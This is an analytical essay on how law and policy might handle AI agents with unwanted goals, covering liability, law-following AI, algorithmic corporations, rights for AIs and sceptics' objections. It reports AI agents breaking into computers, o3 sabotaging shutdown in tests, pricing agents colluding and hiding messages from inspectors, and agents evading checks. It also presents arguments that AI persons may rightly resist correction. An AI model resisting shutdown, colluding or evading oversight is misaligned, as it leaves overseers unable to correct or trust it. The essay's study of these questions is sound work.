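Several American states have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. In 2022 Idaho ruled it out for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person the following year. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies in the state from recognising AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as persons. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about personhood for nature as about personhood for AI. The laws leave open which human should pay when a machine does harm. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would settle that too, by making owners and users responsible.

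Suing the maker works less well if nobody could have foreseen the machine's goal. The warehouse agent's break-in was a foreseeable kind of harm. But suppose the agent that became interested in the weather launches a balloon that brings down a power line. A negligence claim could fail if the developer had tested the agent for months without seeing any such interest. A product defect claim may also fail, because in many American states the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

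The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for advanced AI, which would make developers pay for harm however careful they had been. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing $500,000 in damage for reasons nobody can predict. Strict liability would then cost the developer an average of $500 per agent per year. The developer could respond by testing for longer, raising the price or selling fewer agents, even if it couldn't predict what goals the agents would set. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so liability does less to deter disasters that would cause far more damage than the company could pay for.

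Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable for what AI agents do will never be enough. They imagine a legal system in which courts could hold only the supermarket liable if one of its workers murdered people. The supermarket can vet and supervise its staff, but it can't watch everyone all the time. The worker knows what he is planning and can prevent the murders by not committing them. An AI agent likewise makes countless decisions that nobody reviews, and reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They conclude that the law also needs a way to influence the agent itself.

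Comparing a developer to a supermarket that employs workers understates the developer's control, because the developer makes the agent and can quickly retrain every copy of it. The comparison fits the warehouse manager better, because he had no part in the agent's training.

### Loyal within the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers build agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal, even when ordered to. They think this matters most in high-stakes settings such as government. An official who wants to break the law on a large scale now needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse, but with enough agents that obey any order, the official might not need those people.

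Language models can read statutes and court decisions, so developers could train them to follow a large part of existing law. Lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on the AI agents. This would not require giving the agents rights, because a machine could have duties without them.

A rule against using illegal means would limit the harm from goals that nobody foresaw. If the warehouse agent obeyed the law, it wouldn't break into the contractor's computers, whether it was trying to lower the bill, the meter reading or something else.

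However, developers would have to train agents to obey the law, and training is how machines pick up the wrong goals. An agent might learn to obey only where testers usually look, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to where the coin usually was. The law also permits a lot of harm. Charging the forklifts from an unmetered socket in the company's own yard may be legal, in which case telling an agent only to stay within the law would not prevent it.

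### Seventeen Claudes and a defence contractor

If an AI agent breaks its legal duties, someone has to identify it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in 2030 in which a householder lets an AI system speed up the internet connection. The system starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody recognises the agent named in the logs, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

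Arbel and colleagues say the law would need to identify AIs in two ways. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible person, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity picks out the group of programs that share a goal and act on it together. A penalty has to fall on that group to change its behaviour.

They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty has done so that Betty can carry on, and the law can deter them only by punishing both. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins.

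In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that resisted at all did so more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but the new wording also made the scene more dramatic, and a model trained on many stories might respond to the drama. An equally dramatic warning that didn't mention copies would have been a useful control.

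They avoid having to settle the matter by proposing a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its managing AI would hold a secret digital key and could issue more limited keys to others. One copy might have permission to inspect the network settings, and another to spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid key would count as the company's act, so a court wouldn't have to work out which program was responsible. A public register would name the owner.

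The managing AI would need the company's money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it would have reason to give broad permissions only to AIs that shared those goals. If it chose badly, AIs with other goals would spend the company's resources on their own projects and the company would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to respond to fines much as ordinary companies do.

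Parts of this already exist. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software, although Delaware requires corporate directors to be human. State bans on AI personhood might not block A-corps, because the legal person would be the company, not the AIs inside it. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary use would not be enough, since a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never chose to deal with it, and fraudsters prefer anonymity. They would eventually require agents that take significant public actions to work through an A-corp, and businesses to check the agents' credentials.

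The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning companies run by algorithms, because he thought they would mostly be useful to criminals. Having named owners would address part of that concern. But Arbel and colleagues also want owners to have limited liability, so that they normally lose no more than they put into the company. Suppose an A-corp worth $10,000 can make $3,000 by taking a 10% risk of causing $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the company's own expected loss is only $1,000, so it takes the risk. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners liable if they have underfunded a company, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. Compulsory insurance would be another remedy.

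Fines also deter only an agent that will still need its money when the fine is due. If an agent's only goal is to pass a test tonight, as may have been true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the threat of losing its computing power next month won't deter it.

### Two sellers and an inspector

*Institutional AI* starts from harm that no single agent would cause alone. If two shops each tell an AI agent to earn as much as it can from selling the same product, both agents may learn, without being told to, that they earn more by keeping prices high than by undercutting each other. Customers then pay too much, yet each agent is doing what its owner asked, and an inspector who tested either one alone would find nothing wrong.

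The proposed remedy is to govern the group from outside, regardless of what its members value. Its designers would draw up a "governance graph" setting out who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. People and AI agents would share monitoring and enforcement while the system was running. Ordinary training would continue, but safety would no longer depend on every agent having learned the right values.

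Suppose that keeping prices high earns each agent an extra 40 per week. An inspector has a 50% chance of detecting the arrangement and, if it does, fines each agent 100. The expected fine is 50, so competing pays better. If the agents find a way to coordinate that the inspector detects only 30% of the time, the expected fine falls to 30 and keeping prices high pays better. The framework's weak point is therefore detection, and *Institutional AI* cites research showing that agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking prices and product descriptions.

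An institution also has to measure the right thing. An agent that had learned to satisfy whatever was checking it would treat an inspector as one more check to satisfy. OpenAI's agents tried to get around a check that apparently didn't exist, and a real one would have given them more to exploit. Using AI agents as inspectors makes this harder, because an inspector that rewards good reports might collude with the agents it inspects.

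In this framework, the agents have no claim on anyone. The people in charge can delete an agent even if it has kept every rule. Likewise, the owner of an A-corp could withdraw all its money and close it if the managing AI's goals stopped suiting him. An agent that expects this treatment has less reason to behave well.

### A game both sides lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs rights to remove that problem. They consider machines that have goals people don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as capable as people. Today such a machine would belong to the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company would want to retrain or replace it. The machine would foresee this and have a motive to resist.

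They model the conflict as a game in which people and the AI each choose whether to attack the other. Attacking means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its goals. People could do this by deleting or retraining the AI, for example. The payoffs measure how well each side achieves its goals.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
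| **People hold back** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. People do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

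Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because the AI already expects people to delete it if they can. They also think that giving the AI a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough. People could not credibly promise to respect the right for ever, and it would mostly take from one side what it gave to the other. With the payoffs given, peace would have to be worth at least 5,000 to each side, or 10,000 in total, for neither to be tempted to attack. It is worth only 6,000 in total, so however that is divided, at least one side would still be tempted.

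Trade can increase the total value available to people and AIs. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. They expect a great many ordinary bargains rather than a peace treaty, because if either side broke a treaty there would be nobody left to sue. People might, for instance, provide computing power for an AI's own projects in return for a cancer cure. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and once it had property to lose, fines could start to deter it.

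Suppose trade earns each side an extra 300 a year while peace lasts. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings a one-off gain of 2,000, the difference between 5,000 and 3,000. Seven years of trade are worth 2,100, so a side that expects peace to last at least seven years does better by keeping it.

But trade doesn't remove the danger. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose that peace with trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and that people think the AI will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 6,000*q* to them, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is more than 1/2. If trade makes peace worth 20,000, *q* only has to be more than 1/16. Larger gains from trade reduce how much the two sides need to trust each other, but they always need some trust. Salib and Goldstein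 argue that law could supply some of it by giving each side a settled expectation of what the other will do.

Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs to fit their assumptions, mainly that attacking harms the attacker but that being attacked without fighting back is worse. They accept that other games might describe the situation better. A forum post, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, describes their paper as a notable exception to an almost complete lack of formal models of how people and such machines would interact.

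If an AI could keep its earnings and work for somebody else, its developer might never recover the cost of training it, and so might not build it. A developer could claim a share of the earnings, but the larger the share, the less the AI would gain from peace with humans.

### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to machines of moderate power. People can switch off a weak machine at little risk, and they don't need to offer it anything in return for cooperation. Salib and Goldstein count today's systems as weak. A machine strong enough to reliably overpower humanity may not need anything that people can offer.

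In an intermediate case of the game, suppose the AI becomes so strong that it would get 5,900 by attacking, whatever people did. Peace would then be its better choice only if trade were worth at least 2,900 to it, up from 2,000. People could no longer deter it by threatening to fight back, so peace would depend on how much the AI gained from trading with them.

Salib and Goldstein expect such a machine to gain from trading with people for a long time, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce drug research worth $100 or carry out ten pipe inspections, while a person can carry out one inspection. The machine is better at both jobs. But each inspection takes time in which it could have produced research worth $10, so it gains by paying a person anything less than $10 to do the inspection.

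The arithmetic is right, but it only compares trading with people to leaving them alone. A much stronger machine could also take their resources. Suppose the land and energy that keep the inspector alive would be worth 15 an hour to the machine. By taking them, it would gain 15 and lose at most the 10 it saved by hiring him. Property law normally prevents this, but only if somebody can enforce it against the machine.

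A machine that is growing stronger causes trouble even before it can overpower people. Suppose people expect it to reach that point in five years. At 300 a year, they can count on only 1,500 from trade, less than the 2,000 they would gain by attacking now. The machine may intend to keep trading forever, but it cannot prove this. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about people, who may not keep their promises to a machine as it becomes more capable. Trade makes keeping such promises more valuable, but only while both sides still have something to sell.

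They don't claim that rights would prevent every conflict. Their case is strongest for a long period in which machines and people are both a real danger and useful to each other. If machines went from weak to overwhelming within a few years, the rights would have little time to work, and the machines would have had those years to gather resources lawfully.

### Klara and the dish of the day

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) considers machines that can feel. He argues that an AI should be neither safe nor aligned if it is a person, meaning that it has roughly the moral standing of a human being. He defines a safe AI as one that people can rely on not to act against human interests, and an aligned AI as one whose goals match human goals.

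Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is an "Artificial Friend" with humanlike intelligence and feelings, designed to want nothing more than the good of the girl she serves. She is happy, and she would gladly die to make the girl's life slightly better. He thinks making her was an atrocity, because her makers created a slave who could not even wish to be free. He also cites a cruder case, the talking cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends cuts of its own body to diners and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself.

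Schwitzgebel thinks Klara and the cow lack self-respect, which he considers good in itself. He asks us to imagine looking in a mirror at a train full of passengers, all of whom deserve our respect. If we noticed that we were one of those passengers, it would be strange to decide that this one doesn't deserve respect. A person who respects herself won't always put other people's interests first, so others can't rely on her to be safe in Schwitzgebel's sense. If they oppress her badly enough, she should be ready to rebel, even violently.

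The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building AI servants by comparing them to a man who thinks it over and decides that he likes washing dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel replies that the dishwasher took the job because it suited him and can leave when it no longer does, while Klara can't even want to leave. He accepts that he probably won't persuade classical utilitarians, who judge actions by the pleasure and suffering they cause, since a world full of delighted servants contains plenty of pleasure.

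Schwitzgebel's argument applies only to machines that are persons, with features such as consciousness, the capacity for joy and suffering, and a sense of self. He doubts that anyone will be able to identify such machines within the next twenty years. His test is much harder than Wenger's, which requires only that a machine can create and use knowledge, and Deutsch's, which requires that it can think creatively. If Claude passed Schwitzgebel's test, Anthropic's rule that it must not resist correction would be wrong by his standards, however willingly Claude followed it. His argument gives no reason to object to the rule if Claude is not a person.

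Schwitzgebel says that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals might cause human extinction, so his position carries a serious risk. Humans are not safe in his sense either, but societies cope because they have police and courts and because most people are about equally strong. Societies would find it much harder to cope with a person who could copy herself a million times.

Bengio told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that demands for AI rights were a huge mistake, because granting those rights would eventually mean that people weren't allowed to shut the machines down. He compared doing so to giving citizenship to aliens who turned out to have hostile intentions.

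That objection is strongest against a right to go on existing. It also applies to a right to make contracts, though that sounds much more modest and Salib and Goldstein don't propose to give AIs the vote. A contract is worth little to a machine that the other party can lawfully delete before paying, so any rights that gave a machine a real reason to keep the peace would have to restrict, at least a little, when people could delete it. Bengio is right that this means giving up some control. Salib and Goldstein could reply that once machines are strong enough to fight back, people will have less control to give up than they think.

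A machine can be switched off without being destroyed. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models after retiring them, partly because models that try to avoid being shut down pose safety risks. People can still switch the machine off, and it has less reason to resist. But Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving the weights will reassure an agent only if the weights are what it cares about. An agent that cared about its memories or an unfinished project might resist just as hard.

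Bengio would rather build machines that have no goals to defend. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere, with Mara Garza, that people should avoid creating AI systems whose moral status is unclear. Both could therefore oppose building a machine like Klara. If a company built her anyway and she asked not to be switched off, Bengio would want the company to be free to switch her off, while Schwitzgebel would think she was fully entitled to object.

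## Is it a mistake to make policy about machine goals now?

Some critics think governments shouldn't spend time or money on rules about machine goals. A few deny that machines could have goals worth worrying about. Others accept that they could, but think the danger comes from something else, or that the worry mainly benefits the companies that sell AI. These objections point towards different policies, so accepting one doesn't settle what governments should do instead.

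### Drives without evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2019) argue that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Animals that protected themselves left more descendants, so animals evolved an instinct to stay alive and, in social species like ours, an interest in rank. Zador and LeCun argue that computers did not evolve this way, so a very intelligent machine would serve whatever goals people set for it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, makes a similar case about HAL, the computer in the film *2001* that begs an astronaut not to disconnect it. He argues that the film gave HAL a human fear of death that real machines have no reason to share.

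Zador and LeCun are probably right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a survival instinct. But a machine can act to stay switched on without one, because staying on helps with most tasks, and training can turn a useful habit into a lasting goal. Machines may also go through a kind of selection. *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents LeCun's reassurance and then begins to question it.

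Suppose that 10% of a company's agents persist when someone tries to interrupt them, and that these agents finish 90% of their tasks while the others finish 60%. If the company copies agents in proportion to the tasks they finish, the ratio of persistent agents to the rest grows by half each round. After six rounds, about 56% of the agents are persistent, even though the company didn't intend this. The company could prevent the increase by removing a third of the persistent agents each round, which would cancel their advantage because two-thirds of 90% is 60%. This works only if the company can tell which agents are persistent, which is a reason to monitor them closely.

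LeCun now puts more weight on engineering. He is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to the introduction to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably from designs other than today's language models. He believes such systems will be safe by design because they will pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compares the risk to that of flying.

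This is a better argument than the one about evolution, but it doesn't support leaving machine goals unregulated. Aircraft became safe because authorities certify designs and investigate crashes, and LeCun himself mentions regulation alongside careful engineering. The CoinRun agents also show that a machine may not learn the objective its designers try to build in.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened the objection considerably, because the goal of understanding how a test was scored seems to have been enough to motivate the attack, without any goal of surviving or ruling. However, nobody has shown that a current system seeks power for its own sake, so Zador and LeCun's narrower point about domination still holds.

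### Is general intelligence an illusion?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the idea of artificial general intelligence misleads governments. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he argued that the idea rests on several mistakes. People imagine a machine with unlimited general ability, although every real machine is built for particular tasks and judged on them. They credit it with human motives such as self-preservation. And they assume that enough intelligence would give it power over the physical world, although a computer still needs electricity and equipment, and people to maintain them. Mueller would rather governments regulate particular uses of AI, through authorities that already understand medicine, weapons or copyright.

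Some of the academic literature deserves this criticism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and found that a considerable share tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other inner state. One paper supposes that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues also criticise a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, for addressing harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which inspectors can't test.

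A rule about machine goals doesn't have to assume that the machine is conscious or can do everything. An inspector can look for unwanted goals in the behaviour of a program that only manages warehouses. The July agents had one job, and they didn't need bodies to attack an online company.

Regulating each use separately also leaves a gap. The agent that broke into the heating contractor's computers worked in property management, used energy and did something that would be a computer crime if a person had done it. Three authorities might each think another was responsible. If the underlying model caused the fault, the same fault could appear in a hospital and a bank, and each regulator would see only a single odd case, so somebody has to examine the model itself.

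Mueller's advice is sound for laws about future machines that nobody can describe, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the goals of models that companies already sell. The events of 2026 made it easier to tell these two cases apart.

### Competition for attention

Even if machines can have dangerous goals, worrying about those goals may leave less time for people whom AI is harming today. Zador and LeCun complained in Scientific American that takeover scenarios distract from more mundane and far more likely risks. Bareis and colleagues describe critics who would rather spend money and regulators' time addressing the power of a few large technology companies, or the use of AI by police against vulnerable groups.

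The objection is strongest when applied to reasoning about catastrophes. Even when the evidence is weak, a possible disaster that would kill everyone can seem more urgent than any actual injustice. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who noticed that writers on future technology often begin with an "if" and soon treat the "then" as a problem that needs solving now. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to examine the assumptions behind these scenarios, including who owns the computers and which services already depend on them.

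Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

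This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one AI problem at a time. It is weaker evidence about governments, because an inspector who is testing a model for power-seeking can't use that time to examine software that rejects job applicants. Participants also hadn't lived with years of such headlines, as legislators and their advisers have.

How much the two causes compete depends on the policy. Requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do helps both, because investigators can use the records to find out why an agent broke into a computer or why it turned down an applicant. A laboratory test of whether a model resists changes to its goals doesn't help the rejected applicant.

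Since July 2026, it has also been harder to treat machine goals as only a future harm, because a company has had to deal with the consequences of such goals. The objection about limited staff and money still holds, so governments have a reason to start with measures that address both machine goals and other current harms.

### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, don't think AI needs a special theory of machine goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, because organisations take decades to rebuild their work around a new tool. They consider the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative, meaning that we don't know whether it is above zero.

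Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that took instructions as literally as the paperclip machine would fail at many small jobs first, and a company that had seen those failures would not give it an important one. They also object to policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, since one flaw or one theft could then do enormous damage. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For AI agents, the tools include giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

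These precautions have the large practical advantage that they don't depend on knowing a model's actual goals, since the evidence about those is so hard to interpret. If the warehouse agent can read the heating schedule but can't connect to outside computers, it can't break into the contractor's system, whether its goal is a low bill, a low meter reading or a passing score.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), doubts that handling problems as they arise will always work. He calls this plan the best sceptical reply to fears about AI, and accepts that it has worked for thousands of inventions. But it requires AI to improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and experts can badly misjudge whether it will. Admiral William Leahy, for example, considered himself an expert in explosives and assured President Truman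 that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The July attack supports both sides. It was the kind of limited failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from, and the investigators learned a lot from it. But the barriers meant to keep the agents apart failed, and resilience depends partly on such barriers. The attack also makes it harder to argue that rules about agents with unwanted goals address only a hypothetical problem.

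Narayanan and Kapoor have since found more common ground with people who fear machine goals. In November 2025 they published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The five agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical systems, and that governments should be able to follow what AI companies are doing. They also supported transparency, auditing and reporting. They still disagree about how fast AI will change and how much power it will gain. But someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can support requiring companies to report agents' unwanted conduct, because resilience depends on knowing what went wrong.

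### Power in anyone's hands

Nielsen thinks both camps focus on the wrong thing. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design and help release a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The machine in this story has no goals of its own and does what it is told.

A company can train its model to refuse some requests, but Nielsen expects others, such as armies and some groups that publish their models openly, to want models that refuse less. Removing refusals can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give much more help to someone trying to obtain pandemic viruses.

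The cultist has a real precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, which tried to bring about the end of the world with chemical and biological weapons. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens rather than millions, partly because it never managed to use its weapons well. A superintelligence could help a similar group use them effectively.

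Nielsen worries about what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some undiscovered technology could destroy civilisation and would be cheap and easy to make. If the hypothesis is true, machines that speed up science may find that technology sooner, and it hardly matters whether a person or a machine then uses it.

Nielsen adds that work on alignment may increase the danger. Training with human feedback made chatbots polite enough to sell, which helped make ChatGPT a success and drew enormous investment into the race to build stronger systems. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of disaster is 4% from machines' own goals and 6% from people who misuse AI. If the two are independent, the combined chance is just under 10%. Better alignment might halve the first risk to 2%, but if it also sped up development enough to raise the second to 9%, the combined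 chance would be almost 11%. If misuse rose by a small enough amount, the total would fall. So one can't tell whether alignment makes people safer from how well it controls machines alone.

Nielsen doesn't deny that machines could escape control. Because agents with their own agendas would be profitable, he rejects the suggestion that companies won't build them. He compares work on control to arm exercises for a swimmer, which help but would eventually make the swimmer slower if they were the only training.

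His argument understates how much goals matter. A machine's goals affect whether it helps the cultist, and a machine with a dangerous goal could do harm without one. Laboratories that check every order for genetic material could stop a virus whoever designed it, but those checks would not have stopped the July attack. So governments need to reduce both the number of dangerous things that anyone can do and the number of machines that might do them unasked.

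The objection helps in choosing among policies. Nielsen asks whether a piece of work makes AI companies more central or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. Independent investigators and a public register of incidents build up governance and defences outside the companies. A company that makes its own model more obedient mostly makes AI companies more central, though its customers may be safer for it. Nothing that happened in 2026 weakened his case. The agents in the July attack had an unwanted goal, but they could do damage only because they were good at breaking into computers, and that skill would be just as useful to a criminal.

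### Who gains from the fear?

AI companies may have reasons to encourage the worry about takeover, since a product that might take over the world sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accuses institutes close to the industry of spreading speculation that news media then sensationalise. He also complains that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible and never explains how it would come about. In May 2026 LeCun told people not to listen to the heads of AI companies because he thinks they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). He was talking about forecasts of job losses, but the same suspicion applies to forecasts of takeover.

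The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, and it applies to sceptics too. LeCun chairs a company of his own and argues that human-level AI will need designs other than the ones his rivals sell. Nielsen finds explanations based on self-interest too glib for either side. Many people who fear catastrophe have given up fortunes they could have made building AI, and the sceptics presumably want to stay alive as much as anyone.

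Knowing a company's interests is more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding who is right. If a company says its models are dangerous, outsiders should examine the models, and if it asks for regulation, they should check whether small competitors could afford to comply. The July investigation shows why evidence from such checks is preferable to forecasts. OpenAI chose the investigators, which is a weakness, but their conclusions rest on records of what the agents did rather than on trust in a chief executive.

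Grba also complains that the danger is speculative, but the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that optimists speculate too. They say that for humanity to survive, at least one of four things will probably have to happen: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would. Each possibility faces a difficulty. For example, countries would be tempted to break a ban.

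They compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. If each slice had an even chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of disaster would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%. But the failures may not be independent, because an AI with bad goals might also be good at hiding them. If that raised the chance of the last slice failing to 90%, the chance of disaster would be about 11%.

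This shows that confidence in survival needs reasons, just as confidence in disaster does. That doesn't mean the reasons must be equally strong, since nobody has to explain how humanity will survive every conceivable danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are also considering the next few thousand years. Even a large risk over that period might be little help in deciding which rules to write this year.

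Since the July attack, the charge of speculation is only partly right. Agents with an unwanted goal attacked a company, and officials can study how they did it. Human extinction would require several further steps that nobody has observed, so confident predictions of it are still speculative.

### What 272 experts expected

Nobody can observe the larger dangers, but one can ask people who study AI how likely they think those dangers are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, well before the July attack.

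One of the 24 risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 125 said they knew about this one. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk could cause in the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

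| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thus considered a catastrophe from machine goals about as likely as one from companies and countries racing each other. Yet false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, was among the five risks with the highest average severity, and machine goals were not. The average also includes less extreme harm, and the experts evidently thought false information was more likely to do serious damage short of a catastrophe.

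They also expected precautions to help. Under the second scenario, in which governments and companies take practical and cost-effective measures, the estimate for machine goals fell by eight points, one of the larger drops. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the measures, so one expert could have been judging the effect of strict testing and another the effect of a few guidelines.

Some experts objected to the wording of the risk. One wrote that harm would come from human values imprinted on a model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another doubted that any released system was advanced enough to create its own goals yet. A third replied that such objections took the word "goal" too literally. If a programming agent asked to move a company's records deletes a table as a step in its own checklist, this expert would say it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one.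 A fourth expected many small systems with narrow aims, each doing limited damage, instead of a single superintelligence.

Much of this dispute is about which kind of goal people mean. The definition the experts received includes goals that developers introduce by accident, such as the kind the CoinRun agents learned. The deleted table would be the result of a subgoal. Neither is a final goal that a machine set for itself, so the 17% is not an estimate of the danger from self-set final goals, which probably account for only a small part of that figure.

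The figure may also be too high. The experts chose to take part and rated subjects they worked on, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those forecasts were for disasters that would kill about 800 million people, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

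### How much caution a small chance can justify

Wenger wrote on Continuations that a "non zero likelihood" of catastrophe is enough to call for caution, so he doesn't need to choose between these estimates. If caution means only that somebody should think about the danger, he is right, since that takes little effort. Policies are more burdensome, and a chance above zero isn't enough to justify them.

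A simple test compares what a measure costs with the loss it can be expected to prevent. The measure is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The measure breaks even when *p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*), where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, *C* is the cost of the measure, *r* is the fraction of the risk it removes and *L* is the size of the loss.

The figures for these three measures are invented but not absurd. Companies could report near misses for five years, which would cost $100 million in total and remove 2% of the risk. Outside experts could test all the largest models, which would cost $2 billion and remove 10%. Or governments could halt the largest training runs for five years, which would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and remove half. If the harm occurred, the loss might be $1 trillion or 800 million lives. At $1 million per life, less than a tenth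 of the figure American regulators use, the second loss would be $800 trillion.

| Measure | Breaks even if the loss is $1 trillion | Breaks even if the loss is $800 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting near misses | 0.5% | 0.0006% |
| Outside testing | 2% | 0.0025% |
| Halting the largest training runs | Never | 0.25% |

If the loss is $1 trillion and its probability is 1%, reporting passes and outside testing fails. The halt would fail even if the catastrophe were certain, because it costs $1 trillion and would prevent an expected loss of $500 billion. For the larger loss, reporting and testing pass even at 0.01%, the lowest of the tournament estimates. The halt fails at that probability but passes at 0.35%, so people who accept the same tournaments could reasonably disagree about it. If the probability were one in a billion, even reporting would fail, because it would prevent an expected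 loss of only $16,000.

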